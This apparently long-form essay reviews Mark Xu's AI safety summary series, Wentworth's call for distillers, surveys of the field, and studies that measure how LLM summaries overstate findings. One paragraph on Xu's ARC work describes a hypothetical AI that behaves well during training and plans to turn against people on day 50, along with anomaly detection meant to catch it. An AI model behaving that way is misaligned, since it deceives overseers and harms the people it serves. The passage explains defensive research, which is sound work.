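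Nagy and his colleagues compared formulas for predicting the cost of a technology. They collected data on 62 technologies and tested how well each formula, fitted to earlier years, predicted the later ones. Wright's law did best, slightly ahead of Moore's law. In its general form, Moore's law holds that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law relates cost to experience instead:

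unit cost = *B* · *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is the total number of units ever produced, and *B* and *w* are constants for each technology. Every doubling of *x* lowers the cost by the same percentage. For example, if *w* is 1, each doubling halves the cost.

Xu writes that unit cost is "some constant fraction" of cumulative production, which, taken literally, would mean that costs rise as production grows. He also writes that costs fall exponentially as cumulative production rises exponentially, with a constant ratio between the two rates. That is correct when production grows exponentially, but the law doesn't predict that it will. Xu recognizes this gap in his opinion section, where he asks why production keeps growing.

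He also worked out what would happen if output stopped growing. Suppose a factory makes 150 units this year and its output has been growing by 50 percent a year. It made 100 units last year, about 67 the year before, and so on, for a total of 450 units, or only three years of production at the current level. Xu concluded that even with flat output, cumulative production would keep growing quickly and costs would fall a lot.

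This is true only for the first few years, because each further doubling takes twice as long as the last:

| Years of flat output | Total produced | Unit cost, if each doubling halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 1 |
| 3 | 900 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1,800 | 1/4 |
| 21 | 3,600 | 1/8 |

If output had kept growing by 50 percent a year, the total would have doubled about 12 times in those 21 years, and the cost would have fallen by a factor of several thousand.

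Xu called Wright's law "a strict upgrade" to Moore's law, which seems too strong. When production grows exponentially, both laws predict a steady fall in costs, and Xu himself reports that the data included too few exceptions to separate them clearly. Their predictions differ when output goes flat, as in his example. Moore's law then predicts that costs will keep falling at the same rate, and the data provide little evidence about which law would be right.

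Shulman extended Wright's law into the far future, arguing that Earth has enough resources for many more doublings of cumulative production. The cost of solar panels falls by roughly 20 percent per doubling, so a thousandfold increase in panels, or about ten doublings, would cut it to about a tenth. Costs in information technology fall by about half per doubling, so a thousand years of production at current levels would multiply the technology's cumulative output by about 100 and divide its cost by the same factor.

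Space offers much more room for growth, since Earth receives only about a billionth of the Sun's energy. Xu checked this figure by comparing Earth's size with a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance. The sphere's area is about 2.8 × 10^23 square meters, and Earth intercepts sunlight over a disk of about 1.3 × 10^14 square meters, so it receives about one part in 2.2 billion. Xu used areas of 10^22 and 10^12, which give a ratio of 10 billion, but he called it "about a billion." His errors partly cancel, and a billionth is the right order of magnitude.

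Shulman concluded that if people eventually use these resources, technology will reach its physical limits before the resources run out. This requires Wright's law to hold over a far larger range of production than anyone has observed. Xu valued the exercise mainly because it shows that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue either that production won't grow that much or that costs will stop falling as it does. He compared it to an extrapolation of world economic output by the researcher David Roodman, which reaches infinity in 2047. Xu treated that year as a way to judge how strong an argument for or against explosive growth needs to be, not as a forecast.

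## After the series ended: distillers and field reviews from 2021 to 2026

Xu's series page lists no fifth issue. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, published its first technical report, on how to get a model to tell people what it knows even when they can't check the answer. Xu wrote it with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, whose essay he had summarized in his first issue. By July 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, Xu was working at ARC on mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model starts to reason differently from how it did in training. Suppose an AI checks the date every day and plans to turn against people on day 50. If training stops at day 40, its behavior during training looks perfect. Xu hoped that a tool could detect the first change in the result of that check on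 day 50, before anyone saw the AI do something wrong. In September 2024 Xu posted on estimating tail risk in neural networks, meaning the chance of rare but harmful behavior. As of April 2025, his profile still described him as an alignment researcher at ARC.

### Wentworth's call for distillers

In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for people to specialize in explaining other researchers' work. He gave the example of one of his own posts on abstraction, which he published about two months after working out the rough mathematics because explaining it took so long. He still hadn't written a good account of why the result was interesting.

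Wentworth described two distilling jobs. An independent distiller works alone from published research, explains what it is for, invents new examples and finds the intuitive story behind the argument. Wentworth thought the examples and the story were the hard part. An adjunct distiller works directly with a researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their thinking. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see work in progress, and a good example can speed up the research itself. Wentworth thought the hard part of adjunct distilling was finding someone to work with.

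Wentworth's example of an independent distiller was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. His example of an adjunct was Xu, who had worked with Hubinger and Christiano and written "decent distillations of some of their thoughts." Wentworth believed Xu had done this as a step toward doing technical research himself. He called that a good strategy, though he expected people who stayed with distillation to become better at it.

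Wentworth never names "Intermittent Distillations" in the post, and the praise there was for different writing. The series was independent distilling by Wentworth's definitions, because Xu worked from other people's publications.

Some readers doubted that distilling was a separate activity. One pointed out that original researchers also read, get confused and slowly become less confused, even if they never write down how. Someone who sets out to explain a result may also do original research by discovering that it is wrong. Another reader suspected that the distinction came from thinking of alignment as mathematics, where the product is a theorem that may be badly written but can't be argued with. Much of the field's conceptual work is more like a long argument, with objections, clarifications and retractions spread over blogs, papers and talks. Xu's series fits this description quite well.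 His entry on scaling laws, for instance, went beyond the paper's results to conjecture why pre-training can make small models worse.

A critic of Wentworth's post argued in May 2022 that almost nobody can reliably write good explanations and that the skill is hard to learn alone, so encouragement and prize money would mostly produce mediocre distillations. Wentworth broadly agreed and conceded that his post had not addressed the main bottleneck. But he thought progress should be fairly easy, because good explanations are easier to recognize than most other kinds of good work.

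Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall tried to teach distillation. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) invited people who knew the basics of AI safety to a six-week trial that September, in groups of three or four with a facilitator. Participants would spend two weeks deciding what makes a distillation useful and how to write one, three weeks writing their own, and the last week reviewing whether their ideas had worked. The organizers admitted that they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. One applicant thought the beginning was too theoretical and suggested that people write something short in the first week and get feedback. That seems right, since Wentworth's optimism rested on how easy the results are to judge.

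The practicum was one of several such projects in 2022, including a student contest. In a later review of *Call For Distillers*, a LessWrong user wrote that some of the results were great but many "kinda meh," and that the word "distillation" in a title now put them off. People naturally write distillations to learn a subject, so most of the writers were not yet skilled. The reviewer noted that Wentworth had asked for distillers, but the community had mostly responded with distillations.

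Skilled writers also had trouble sustaining distillation work. The journal Distill, which had published "Research Debt," went on hiatus in July 2021, the month of Xu's last issue. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) attributed the hiatus largely to burnout. Each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualization expert, and universities rarely reward such work. Xu's format took much less work, since it needed only one person who was going to read the papers anyway.

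### Other reviews of the field

Other writers tried to cover more of the research than Xu did. In 2021 Peter Hase and Owen Shen published 70 summaries of papers on interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, with links to another 90. The blogger Larks reviewed the year's output of AI safety organizations every December from 2016 to 2021 to help donors choose between them. The "Shallow review" series lists what technical safety researchers are working on. Its December 2025 edition, the third, organizes about 800 links by research agenda, and its editors say they spent only about two hours on each entry. The second edition of the official International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed.

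| | Scope | Frequency | Choice of works | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent Distillations | Anything relevant to AI safety | Four issues in 2021 | Xu's own, with no stated policy | On every work |
| Hase and Shen | Interpretability | Once | 70 recent papers | On the state of the field |
| Larks | AI safety organizations | Yearly, 2016 to 2021 | Each organization's output that year | On where to donate |
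| Shallow review | Technical AI safety | Yearly since 2023 | As much of the year's work as possible | Some general remarks, and links to critiques |
| International AI Safety Report | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and safeguards | Yearly since 2025 | Evidence relevant to policymakers | No policy recommendations |

A broad review can support findings that summaries of six papers, like Xu's, can't. Hase and Shen noticed that interpretability papers from computer vision, language and general machine learning conferences formed three groups that mostly didn't cite each other. They also found that researchers had proposed too many competing ways to evaluate interpretability methods. Even after researchers chose one, it was often unclear which other methods they should compare a new method with. But a reader who wants to know whether a particular argument is sound will get more from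 an entry by Xu than from a line in a list of 800 links.

The reviews also differ in who checks them. Larks shared draft sections with the organizations he was judging. The International AI Safety Report goes through outside reviewers and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organizations. This makes it slow, and it is unlikely to be as blunt as Xu was because so many people have to accept it. But an author reading Xu's summary of their own work would probably have quickly caught some of his mistakes, such as the one about how much research a doubling of productivity requires.

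### The accuracy of AI-written summaries

Readers can now ask a language model to summarize a paper. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for conclusions that were broader in the summary than in the original. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a finding about some patients became one about patients in general. It might also change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

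One abstract, for example, reported that among women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk, which turns a correlation in one group of women into a general claim about cause and effect.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the number of texts with broad conclusions, out of 100 medical abstracts:

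| | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee speculated that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, helped.

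For the 100 full articles, they also had medical experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad conclusions, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when broad conclusions are common. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had contained one, the same odds ratio would mean that about 68 percent of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the experts' share.

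A broader conclusion can still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence supported it. Their method counts a change from "did not" to "does not" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats as broadening, though few readers would mind it. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a survey-based follow-up, raises the possibility that models overuse unqualified statements because they overrate their credibility. But one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, often justified its ratings by citing other research on the subject, which the follow-up says may sometimes be appropriate.

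All of these models are now old, but tests of newer ones have found similar problems. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate one human summary and five AI summaries of each text without knowing who wrote them. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the texts ranged from popular science and academic talks to fiction and EU law. Depending on the model, the workers ranked the human summary above the AI one 66 to 90 percent of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence. A reader who judges summaries by how smoothly they read could therefore easily prefer a less accurate one.

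Human and model summaries both contained material from outside the source, but the humans' additions were more often context and the models' were more often fabricated. On popular science, the human summaries looked less accurate than the models' average when Liu and colleagues checked them only against the source, but not when they checked them against outside knowledge. Xu's summaries also add context, and a strict comparison with the original would count that context against him even when it was true.

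Models often change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five mostly small models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases sounded more or less certain than the original. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. People also inflate claims, and earlier studies suggest that this happens to about 30 percent of findings on their way through the media. The effect can grow with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five, which is a reason to avoid summaries of summaries.

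Abstracts may contribute to the problem. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on one publisher's journals and found that, in some fields, the model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from its abstract than from its discussion section. A system that can't get past a paywall can read only the abstract.

Reviewing many papers at once is harder than summarizing one. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven AI systems that search for sources and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and counterevidence. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that it was materially stronger than the evidence. One report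 concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the newer method's images, but the older method scored higher on a benchmark in the same paper.

Across four sets of questions, 25 to 27 percent of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had been the most faithful in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so a good result on one kind of summary may not carry over to another. The test is demanding because it counts limits that only a determined skeptic would look for. Singha Roy and colleagues didn't apply it to human reviews, some of which would surely do badly too.

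These results are relevant to Xu's summaries, which sometimes contain the same kind of mistake, as in his description of BoMAI's safety guarantee. His opinions are harder to compare with a model's because there is no original text to check them against.

The closest evidence on opinions comes from medicine. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short review of the research on one clinical question. Three older models, Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered the same questions from abstracts. Each specialist then rated all four answers to each of five other questions without knowing who had written them. Sonnet scored 9.12 out of 10 for correctness, and the experts scored 9.14. But the specialists preferred the human answer in 26 of 50 cases, about twice what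 chance would give, and correctly identified it in 32. Asked how they had recognized the human author, they most often mentioned focus, completeness and good references. They mentioned expert opinion and judgment in eight of the 50 explanations.
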